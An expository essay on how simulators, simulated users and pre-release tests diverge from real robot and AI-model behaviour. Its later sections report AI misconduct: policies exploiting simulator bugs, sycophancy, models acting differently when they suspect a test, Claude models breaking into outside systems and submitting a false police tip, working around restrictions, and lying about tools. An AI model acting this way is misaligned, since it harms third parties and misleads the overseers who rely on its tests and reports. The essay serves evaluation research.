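D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε))

| Error per step, ε | Standard bound (γ = 0.99) | Corrected bound |
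|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 66.4 |

No smaller bound is possible. Suppose a walking robot earns one point per step and has a 0.001 chance at each step of falling, after which it earns nothing. In a simulator that leaves out falls, the robot's value is 100, but the true value is 91.

The possible loss doubles if an engineer uses the simulator to choose the policy, because the simulator's estimates may be too low for the policy that is really best and too high for another, each by up to the bound. With ε = 0.001, the engineer could pick a policy up to 18 points worse than the best one.

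The lemma is less useful for predicting how a particular robot will do. Total variation ignores how far apart two outcomes are, so if a simulator with no randomness places a foot one millimetre from where it really lands, ε is 1. The corrected bound is 99 out of 100, even though the millimetre may make no difference. The lemma also uses the largest error anywhere, whereas *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that uses the average error over the situations the policy visits in the simulator. A low average is reassuring for a fixed policy that stays where the simulator is accurate, but training changes which situations the policy visits.

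### Policies that exploit simulator errors

Suppose an engineer compares 100 equally good policies in a simulator whose errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the policy with the highest score will appear about 12.5 points better than it is. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this the simulation optimization bias. Training compares far more than 100 policies, and it can also move the policy towards situations where the simulator's errors are largest.

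In one of the best-known cases, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a physics simulation in the 1990s. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that creatures bred for jumping evolved to use a bug in the collision code, which let them launch themselves into the air by knocking two body parts together at the corners. This resembles the bug that threw the can out of the basket, except that this one raised the creatures' score.

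Singh documents a modern case in which the simulator was a neural network that predicts a robot's next state from its recent states and motor commands. Singh trained three such networks on 200 seconds of recorded walking that included no falls, then trained a policy inside each. These policies scored between 3.8 and 5.1 in their own simulators, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the network released by the method's developers. In a separate physics engine, the three policies fell in every episode, while the policy from the released network fell in 10%.

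A higher simulated score was a warning sign for two reasons. The simulators had almost no way to represent failure, and ended at most 0.2% of episodes in a fall. The failed policies' simulated states and commands were also about seven times as far from the training data as those of a policy known to walk.

A common defence is to train several networks and reduce the reward wherever their predictions disagree. When Singh tried this on the same recordings, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode. In a later simulator trained on much more data, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each episode immediately. Singh had no real robot and used a physics engine in place of one throughout. The results are still good evidence that the policies were exploiting the learned simulators, because they failed as soon as they were run outside the simulator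 they had been trained in.

### System identification

Engineers can reduce the gap through system identification, which means measuring the robot and adjusting the simulator to match. Singh used it to build the physics engine's model of ANYmal D.

1. Take recordings of the commands sent to each joint and the forces and movements that followed.
2. Fit a model of the motors to the recorded forces. The best fit included a delay of 20 milliseconds.
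3. Try 108 combinations of settings for friction, contact, joint inertia and joint damping, and keep the one that best reproduces the movements.
4. Replay commands from recordings not used in the fitting and compare the simulated motion with the recorded motion.

The new simulator predicted the robot's movement well for about half a second. After two seconds, its predictions were less accurate than assuming the robot had not moved. Even so, a policy that already walked in the original simulator fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the new one. A policy that observes the robot's current state can correct for errors as they arise, whereas replayed commands are fixed in advance. Long-range prediction error alone may therefore understate how useful a simulator is for testing policies.

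System identification, which fits a simulator's settings to recordings of the real robot, fails where the recordings provide too little information. A recording of a robot trotting on flat ground doesn't show how it would move on ice or stairs. Errors in different settings can also cancel out, so a simulator with too much friction and too strong a motor can match the recording but may predict the wrong motion on another surface. The fit also becomes outdated as the robot wears or carries a different load.

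### Domain randomisation

When engineers don't know which simulator settings match the real world, they can use domain randomisation, which trains a policy on many different settings. They choose a range for each uncertain property, such as mass, friction or lighting, and draw new values at random for every training episode. A policy that copes with the full ranges should also cope with the real values if they fall within them.

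Josh Tobin and colleagues popularised domain randomisation in 2017. They trained a network only on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it could locate real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robotic hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube entirely in simulation, using a version of the method that automatically widened the range of random variation as the policy improved. The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts that needed 15 face turns, but in only 20% of those that needed 26.

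Randomisation cannot help with a property that is not varied. Hickok varied the lighting, cameras, background and robot colour in most training episodes, but none of these would prepare a policy for a lighter bin. Very wide ranges can also reduce performance, since a policy that has to work on both ice and rubber may walk more slowly on an ordinary floor than one trained for that floor.

### Adding real data

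Singh's experiments suggest that trying to correct a learned simulator by training it further on data from the real system can stop it from producing working policies, even when its predictions improve. Singh took the released network, which produced policies that could walk, and continued training it on data from the physics engine. All 18 resulting copies predicted both the next step and the next eight steps more accurately than before, but 13 no longer produced policies that walked. With the original training settings, as few as 20 training updates caused this.

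Singh also trained new simulators on 6 million steps of data from the physics engine. One of them predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the released network at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But a policy known to walk fell in 39% of episodes in this simulator, and never fell in the released network. Singh attributes the falls partly to design mistakes, including too little training and poorly scaled inputs. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using prediction accuracy to test a simulator than against adding data.

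One way to test a simulator is to run a policy already known to work inside it and measure the reward the policy earns. Across 19 simulators, this reward predicted which ones would produce walking policies better than eight-step prediction error did. This was a secondary analysis on one robot, but the test takes few resources, and any team with a working policy could use it. It would not reveal every error that a new policy might exploit.

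### Rebuilding real scenes

Engineers can also copy a particular room into a simulator. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, do this from ordinary video.

1. Film the room for a few minutes, and film the robot separately.
2. Work out where the camera was in each frame, then fit a cloud of small coloured discs that reproduces the view from every angle. This technique is called Gaussian splatting.
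3. Extract solid surfaces from the cloud and load them into a physics engine.
4. Attach the robot's discs to its joints so that its appearance changes correctly as it moves.
5. Generate 3D models of the movable objects from photographs and place them in the scene.

Filming takes 5 to 10 minutes, and building the simulated room takes about 30 minutes on one graphics card. The team also trains each policy briefly on simulated examples from other scenes to adapt it to the rendered images. The correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.9.

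A video captures shape and appearance much better than weight or slipperiness. Hickok adjusted the reconstructed objects to match the real ones, but the difference in the bin's mass still mattered. A reconstruction also shows the room as it was on the day someone filmed it, so moving the furniture means editing the scene or filming again.

### Video models as simulators

A world model is a neural network that predicts what a system will observe next from its past observations and its actions. Engineers can run it as a simulator by feeding its predictions back in, without writing equations of motion. Recent versions generate video.

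In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's Veo 2 video model to test robot policies. They trained it further on robot recordings so that it could take an image of a scene and a series of planned arm positions and generate matching video from four cameras. The policy chooses its next movements based on the generated video, and the model then extends the video. People watched the eight-second videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

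The team also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects or change the background, then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For one policy, the model correctly predicted that distractors would hurt performance least and that handling an unfamiliar object would hurt it most. The simulations also revealed hazards. When told to close a laptop, the simulated robot did so without first removing a pair of scissors, and the real robot did the same when the team set up the scene. But objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the videos, especially when the robot was handling something small.

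Waymo uses its world model to rerun recorded drives with different actions, for example to see whether a car that yielded could safely have gone first. Engineers can change the road layout, traffic signals or the behaviour of other road users. They can also turn dashcam video into the camera and lidar data a Waymo car would have received.

A model trained on recordings can combine familiar things, such as snow and palm trees, into scenes that the recordings don't contain. Predicting correctly what happens next is harder. Singh's networks were trained on data with no falls, and they predicted hardly any. Broad pretraining helps, because the training data for a model such as Genie 3 probably shows many things falling over and many elephants walking. It is much less likely to show how an elephant responds to a car that brakes sharply in front of it.

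Robot recordings have a related bias because they mostly show successes. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 world-model configurations on actions that should fail, such as gripping an object too weakly. The models often showed the robot succeeding anyway. Realistic-looking video was a poor guide to whether a model followed the robot's actions, and larger models were not reliably better.

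Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, checked such predictions by carrying out the actions. They took successful recordings, altered the robot's movements from a chosen moment on, and ran the altered movements on a real arm or in a physics engine. They then trained the world models further on the verified failures and successes. In two tests on a real arm, models given extra training on successes alone predicted outcomes that looked more like success for 90% of the failures. After training on both, the share was 33%.

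A world model can mistake fewer failures for successes simply by predicting failure more often. On one set of simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues' training cut the share of failures that the model accepted as likely successes from 80% to 30%, but the share of real successes that it rejected rose from 31% to 38%. On another set, the model accepted only 2.5% of failures but rejected 99% of successes, so it could barely tell them apart. A developer therefore has to measure both how often a world model accepts failures and how often it rejects successes.

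A developer can check a model's prediction about a dropped cup by dropping one, but can't stage a tornado. If an event is rare but has been recorded, the developer could remove every recording of it, train the model on the rest, and compare its predictions with what happened. This tests only the action that the recorded driver took. It is also hard to do with a model pretrained on internet video, which may contain the same kind of event. For scenes that nobody has recorded or can stage, a realistic generated video is useful for finding possible problems, but it is weak evidence that a car would handle them safely.

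### How well simulated and real success rates agree

Several recent studies ran the same policies in simulation and on real robots. *DREAM* (2026) and *GSWorld* (2025) used reconstructed scenes. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) and the Gemini Robotics Team used learned world models. In the table, r is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates.

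| Study | Policies | Tasks | Agreement | Simulated success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hickok | 5 | 4 | Same ranking, r = 0.90 | 9 to 31 points too high |
| *DREAM* | 3 | 2 | Same ranking, r = 0.98 and 0.99 | Mostly 7 to 14 points too low |
| *GSWorld* | 2 | 4 | Same order wherever the real scores differed | 9 and 11.5 points too low on average |
| Gemini Robotics Team | 8 | 5 | Accurate ranking, strong correlation | Too low |
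| *Interactive World Simulator* | 4 types, at several stages of training | 4 | Strong correlation | Slightly too high |

The rankings agree well, but the simulated success rates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so developers cannot apply a standard correction. Correlation doesn't detect these errors because constant differences and changes of scale don't affect it. If three policies fail 1%, 2% and 4% of the time in simulation and 10%, 20% and 40% of the time in reality, the correlation is 1 even though the simulator understates every failure rate tenfold. Hickok's best system failed 16% of its simulated trials and 36% of its real ones.

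The rankings also look more impressive than they are because they cover so few policies. A simulator that ranked three policies at random would get the whole order right one time in six, and with five policies, one time in 120. In all five studies, the people who built or adapted the simulator also tested it. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tested three simulators that other groups had built, using 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones on nine tasks. The simulators' average rank correlations were only 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. Training the policies briefly in the best simulator raised its correlation to 0.88, although the researchers warn that too much of this training makes the policies overfit to the simulator.

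Agreement between simulation and reality also varies with the kind of task. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with 752 real trials of picking up objects, but less certain results for opening and closing things, which had fewer real trials. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation was 0.96 for general tasks and fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. The policy struggled with those three in simulation, possibly because small errors in contact matter most when the robot has little room for error.

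Even an accurate success rate doesn't show whether a robot behaved safely. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked simulated robots for spills, collisions and other safety violations, and found at least one in 6% to 21% of successful episodes. Two policies with nearly the same success rate differed by six percentage points in how often they broke the safety rules. When the team repeated some tests on a real arm, the results only partly matched the simulation.

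### Doyle's catch

The safety researcher David Woods named the gap between a demonstration and a working system "Doyle's catch", after the control engineer John Doyle. Woods argued in 2016 that simulation and prototyping tools had become so good that engineers could demonstrate almost anything under sufficiently ideal conditions. A working system also has to cope when conditions are not ideal, and engineers can learn little from the demonstration about how much work that will take. OpenAI's robotic hand was a remarkable demonstration, but it failed on four out of five of the hardest Rubik's Cube scrambles.

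The correlation studies have the same limitation because they mostly compare policies that still fail often. A simulator can rank those policies correctly if it reproduces common mistakes, such as missing an object or dropping it. Once developers have fixed these mistakes, more of the remaining failures are likely to come from things the simulator leaves out. The studies run too few real trials to measure how often those failures happen. Even if a robot had succeeded in all 45 of Hickok's real trials, the result would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that it fails less than about 6% of the time.

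## Where simulated users and test environments depart from real use

Developers of text-based customer-service agents have to simulate people rather than physical effects such as friction and motor delays. In the usual test, a second language model plays the customer, a mock database and a few tools stand in for the company's systems, and a script scores the outcome.

In one τ-bench task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the script gives a score of one if the final database records the return correctly and zero if it doesn't. Developers can run thousands of these tests without hiring anyone.

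The mock database and the simulated customer both leave out parts of real use. The database changes only when the agent changes it, whereas a real airline may sell the last seat to somebody else while the customer is still deciding. It is harder to check what the simulated customer leaves out, because real people have to attempt the same tasks for comparison.

### Replacing the simulated customer with people

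Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared human and simulated users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, with three people attempting each task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent (GPT-5.2), the database and the script stayed the same.

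The researchers summarise how closely a simulator resembles people in an index from 0 to 100, which is the average of six scores. Four of these cover behaviour: communication style, how customers give information, how they clarify things, and how they react to errors. Each behaviour score averages several simple measurements, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If a measurement is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

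100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages and GPT-4o in 1.0%, which gives a score of 7.

The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rate with simulated customers matches its rate with real ones. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the difference between the two rates at each level, and average the differences. An average difference of 0.119 gives a score of 88.1. People and language models also rate the same conversations in a survey, and the sixth score falls as their ratings diverge.

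The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When the researchers compared groups of people with each other, the index was 92.7.

| Score | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People compared with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Giving information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rates | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
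| Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Communication style accounts for about two fifths of the gap, and some of that may be harmless, since one of the style measurements counts dashes. A developer probably cares most about the agent's success rates, where DeepSeek-V3.1 came within four points of the human score. GPT-4o did at least as well there, despite scoring only 31.5 on style. The index is therefore a better guide to whether a simulator behaves like a customer than to whether it gives the right test result. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the separate scores alongside the index.

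### Customers who are too easy to serve

A person returning an air purifier gave only a name and postcode, ran into an authentication error, tried again, and wasn't sure which order it was. The conversation took eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o played the same customer and wrote in full sentences. In an airline task where the agent opened the wrong booking, the person twice replied "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

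Simulated customers were more uniform and more cooperative than people, gave more of their information at the start, and rarely used accusatory language. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. UserLM-8b, a small model trained to imitate users, averaged 4.8 order numbers, e-mail addresses or similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

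The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people. It completed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A developer relying on the simulator with the highest completion rate would have seen a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, which is about two-fifths too low.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to simulated customers who spare the agent ambiguity, impatience and missing information. This is plausible, but replacing the customer changes all these habits at once, so the experiment can't show which matters most. With the four simulators that developers had specially trained to behave like users or people, however, the agent succeeded less often than with real customers. The researchers think this is because those models were bad at following complicated instructions, so a lower success rate doesn't by itself show that a simulated customer is more realistic.

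Instructing the simulated user to act more like a person did not fix the problem. In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, up from 7% and further from the human rate of 6%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its error on success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

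More capable models are not reliably better simulators. Zhou and colleagues compared the index with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes, and found a dependable relationship only among OpenAI's GPT models. This may be because developers train assistants to be clear, patient and helpful, qualities that customers often lack.

### Measuring the variety of real users

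A simulator can match users on average without behaving like any of them. If half of all users write one line and the other half write a page, a simulator that always writes half a page has the right average length. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the whole range of behaviour, testing 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks.

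1. Take real conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million exchanges between people and chatbots, and have a language model work out what each user wanted.
2. Give each goal to the simulator and let it pursue that goal with a fixed assistant.
3. Have a language model describe the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation, including how the user makes requests, gives background and responds to the assistant.
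4. Turn each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions lie close together, and sort them all into 500 clusters.
5. Compare P(c), the share of real conversations in cluster c, with Q(c), the share of simulated ones.

The first measure of the gap is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)]

It is large when real users often do things that the simulator rarely does. If a cluster holds 0.8% of the real conversations and 0.1% of the simulated ones, it adds 0.008 × ln 8, or about 0.017. Swapping P and Q gives the backward divergence, which is large when the simulator often does things that real users rarely do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence covers both kinds of error by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

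JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

This measure is zero when the two distributions are identical. To set a realistic minimum, the researchers matched each real conversation with a similar one from a different real user.

| Who plays the user | JS, coding | JS, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| humanlm-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
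| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |

Even the best simulators differed from real users much more than real users differed from each other, especially on writing tasks. UserLM-8b did best on writing, but its developers had trained it on WildChat, so it may have seen some of the test conversations. Larger models were again not reliably better simulators, since the smaller Llama model beat the larger one on both tasks.

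These results depend on a language model's descriptions of behaviour, but people seem to find the clusters meaningful too. Fifteen volunteers each looked at sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with the one third expected from guessing.

In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the assistant realistically when simulating a coder, but it was far too friendly. It asked for alternatives, rejected proposed solutions and pointed out errors about as often as real users. However, it failed to reproduce users who write tersely, give orders and treat the exchange as a transaction. It also invented a kind of user who greets the assistant formally, thanks it enthusiastically and says goodbye.

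A simulator that works well for one kind of task may work badly for another. The small model humanlm-opinion was among the closest to real users on coding, but it scored only 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index for customer service. Developers can't assume that a simulator with a high general ranking suits their own users.

Mehri and colleagues also tried combining two simulators by choosing one at random for each conversation. On coding, combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 gave a divergence of 0.226, compared with 0.246 for the better of the two alone. That closed about 9% of the gap to the real-user minimum. On writing, it closed less than 2%.

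In theory, a mixture of two user simulators is never further from real users than the two are on average, but it is closer than the better one only if their errors partly cancel out. Combining Gemma-4-31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly but is further from real users, raised the coding divergence from Gemma's 0.297 to 0.346. A mixture also cannot produce a kind of user that neither simulator produces.

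### What the scorer misses

A realistic simulated customer is little help if the scoring script gets the outcome wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' study, human judges considered 70.6% of the conversations the script marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes.

An agent that pleases a customer by granting a refund against company policy may still deserve to fail. But the script also fails agents that solve the problem in reasonable ways it wasn't written to accept, and other researchers have found mistakes in τ-bench's tasks and scoring. Rejecting reasonable solutions may explain part of the gap in success rates, because the agent would fail if a person settled for a sensible alternative but pass if a simulator stuck closely to its instructions.

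Using a language model as the judge introduces a different error. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human representative higher by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A developer who relied on these ratings would greatly overestimate how pleasant customers found the agent to deal with.

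### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testing with real users can also mislead developers if they measure the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

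The update had generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, including those on behaviour. OpenAI had also given it to a small number of real users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results.

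OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together made the model more sycophantic. One rewarded the model in training for responses that users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial tended to reward the same behaviour as the training. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether that approval came from flattery. A short trial can also miss harm that builds up over time. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT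 changes over time.

OpenAI says that people were also using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work. A model's tendency to agree does more harm when a user asks about leaving a marriage than when they ask about formatting a spreadsheet.

Two days of live use made the model's sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics are good. The new tests should catch another sycophantic model, but expert testers' doubts may be more useful for catching problems nobody has written a test for.

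### Evaluation awareness

A test can also mislead because the model recognises it as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Simulated users may make tests easier to recognise. When GPT-5-mini played a customer, it used dashes in 59% of its messages, compared with 1.7% for people. In Mehri and colleagues' study, a simple classifier could tell descriptions of real and simulated users apart at least 90% of the time. An agent might learn to detect similar clues, though replaying real conversations removes some of them.

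Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests. It behaves badly at a rate a when it thinks it is being tested and at a rate b when it doesn't. If the recognised and unrecognised tests are otherwise alike,

measured failure rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its live failure rate is b, so the measurement error is r × (a − b), regardless of the number of tests. With r = 80%, a = 0.1% and b = 1%, the developer measures 0.28%, although the true rate is 1%. Running a million tests would reduce the standard error to about 0.005 percentage points, which would make the developer more confident in an estimate that is still wrong by 0.72 points.

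If recognition does not change behaviour, a and b are equal and the error disappears. There is some evidence that it does. Upstox, an Indian financial news site, summarised Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.6, which explicitly reasoned about whether it was being trained or tested. Anthropic reported a "moderate effect" on safety-related behaviour and said the model generally became more compliant when it suspected a test. The company did not think this was hiding important problems, because it also studied the model's internal workings and watched its behaviour in pilot deployments. That defence is reasonable, but it relies on evidence from outside the tests.

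Models can also mistake the real world for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They often reasoned that what they could reach was a simulation.

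Anthropic at first took this reasoning at face value. It later reran the models from points in the original records, in some cases after changing the evidence in front of them. The results differed between models:

- With Claude Mythos 5, clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
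- An internal research model had stopped during the original incident as soon as it concluded that the systems were real. In most of the reruns, however, it carried on.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise included it. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised this.

These experiments are better evidence than a model's own account because they change the model's input and measure what it does next. They suggest that belief in a simulation can matter but does not fully explain the behaviour. They also show that developers can't measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. Studies of its internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements did not always match its internal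 state.

Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Opus 4.6 would look safer because it became more careful when it suspected a test, while a model that takes risks because it thinks nothing is real could look more dangerous. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Since they were correct, Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to real systems.

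Anthropic says its tests before release had given no indication of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. It describes building tests that represent a model's behaviour in deployment as an open research problem.

### When a test acts on the real world

Letting a model use real websites makes a test more realistic, but the model's actions then have real effects, and the developer relies on instructions and access limits to prevent harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which these safeguards failed. Claude models submitted forms they should not have, got around data access restrictions and, in some cases, exploited software flaws. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.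 Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents.

In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a false one. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, more than 11 weeks later.

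The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that they did not rule out submitting forms. On most pages, such as one with a search box, this gap would have been harmless. Whoever wrote the instructions had to anticipate what a random page might contain, which is the same problem the tests are supposed to help with.

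A longer list of forbidden actions would not have prevented all the cases. Anthropic describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A model with this habit may also try to work around the boundary of the test.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outside organisations, but the tests must now use copies of websites or no web at all. The copies need to include awkward pages too, and few developers would think to build a police tip form into a test of general web browsing.

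## Forecasting live behaviour before release

Users of an existing system supply awkward test cases every day, so developers don't have to invent every one. A company about to replace its chatbot can take conversations people had with the old one and see how the new one would have replied. For failures too rare to show up that way, the company can extrapolate from near misses, or make the failures artificially common and correct for this afterwards. It can also try the new system on live traffic before everyone depends on it.

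### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, in which OpenAI replays conversations.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
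3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that a grading model will follow for each kind, and count how often each one occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

People wrote all the user messages, so the method avoids the unnatural habits of simulated users. But the old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation. The new model writes only one reply, so the replay doesn't show how the user would have reacted to it. The team tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

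The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of its three predecessors. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, the programming agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the study provides little evidence about those uses. They tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned.

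The GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, since nobody on the team looked at the live results before the forecasts were final. But the team revised those forecasts in April 2026, after the model's release, because it had made the replay more realistic. It reconstructed the forecasts for the two earlier releases after the fact.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI usually checks for disallowed content with a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the replay on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, which gave 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay got the direction right in 12 of these, and the difficult prompts in 7.

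Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties in which no model produced extremist content, so the prompts gave no indication of whether it would become more common in live use. In the 14 cases where the live rate changed less, the replay was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. The replay's advantage is therefore in detecting large changes.

The replay also forecasts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. But many rates hardly change from one model to the next, so a developer could also do well by assuming that they never do. The replay beat this no-change forecast for only 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4 and had no overall advantage (p = 0.66, meaning that chance alone would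 give a result at least this favourable about two times in three). An earlier version of the analysis gave a more favourable p = 0.20 because it contained a copying error in one of the previous model's rates.

The table gives some of the results Williams and colleagues report, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
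| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. Its worst error was to underestimate the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something.

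The replay was more accurate than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. The first result makes the replay look better than it is, because the no-change forecast is always wrong about rates chosen for having changed, and nobody knows before release which rates those will be. A large forecast change is still a good reason to read the replies behind it. A developer who had done so for lying about tools would have found a real problem.

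### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because its software differs from the live service or because people's conversations have changed. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own live use. If R is the rate of a behaviour in that second replay, then

live rate / forecast = (live rate / R) × (R / forecast)

The live rate and R are based on conversations from the same period, so the first factor reflects differences between the test environment and the live service. The second factor compares two replays in the same environment, so it reflects the change in conversations.

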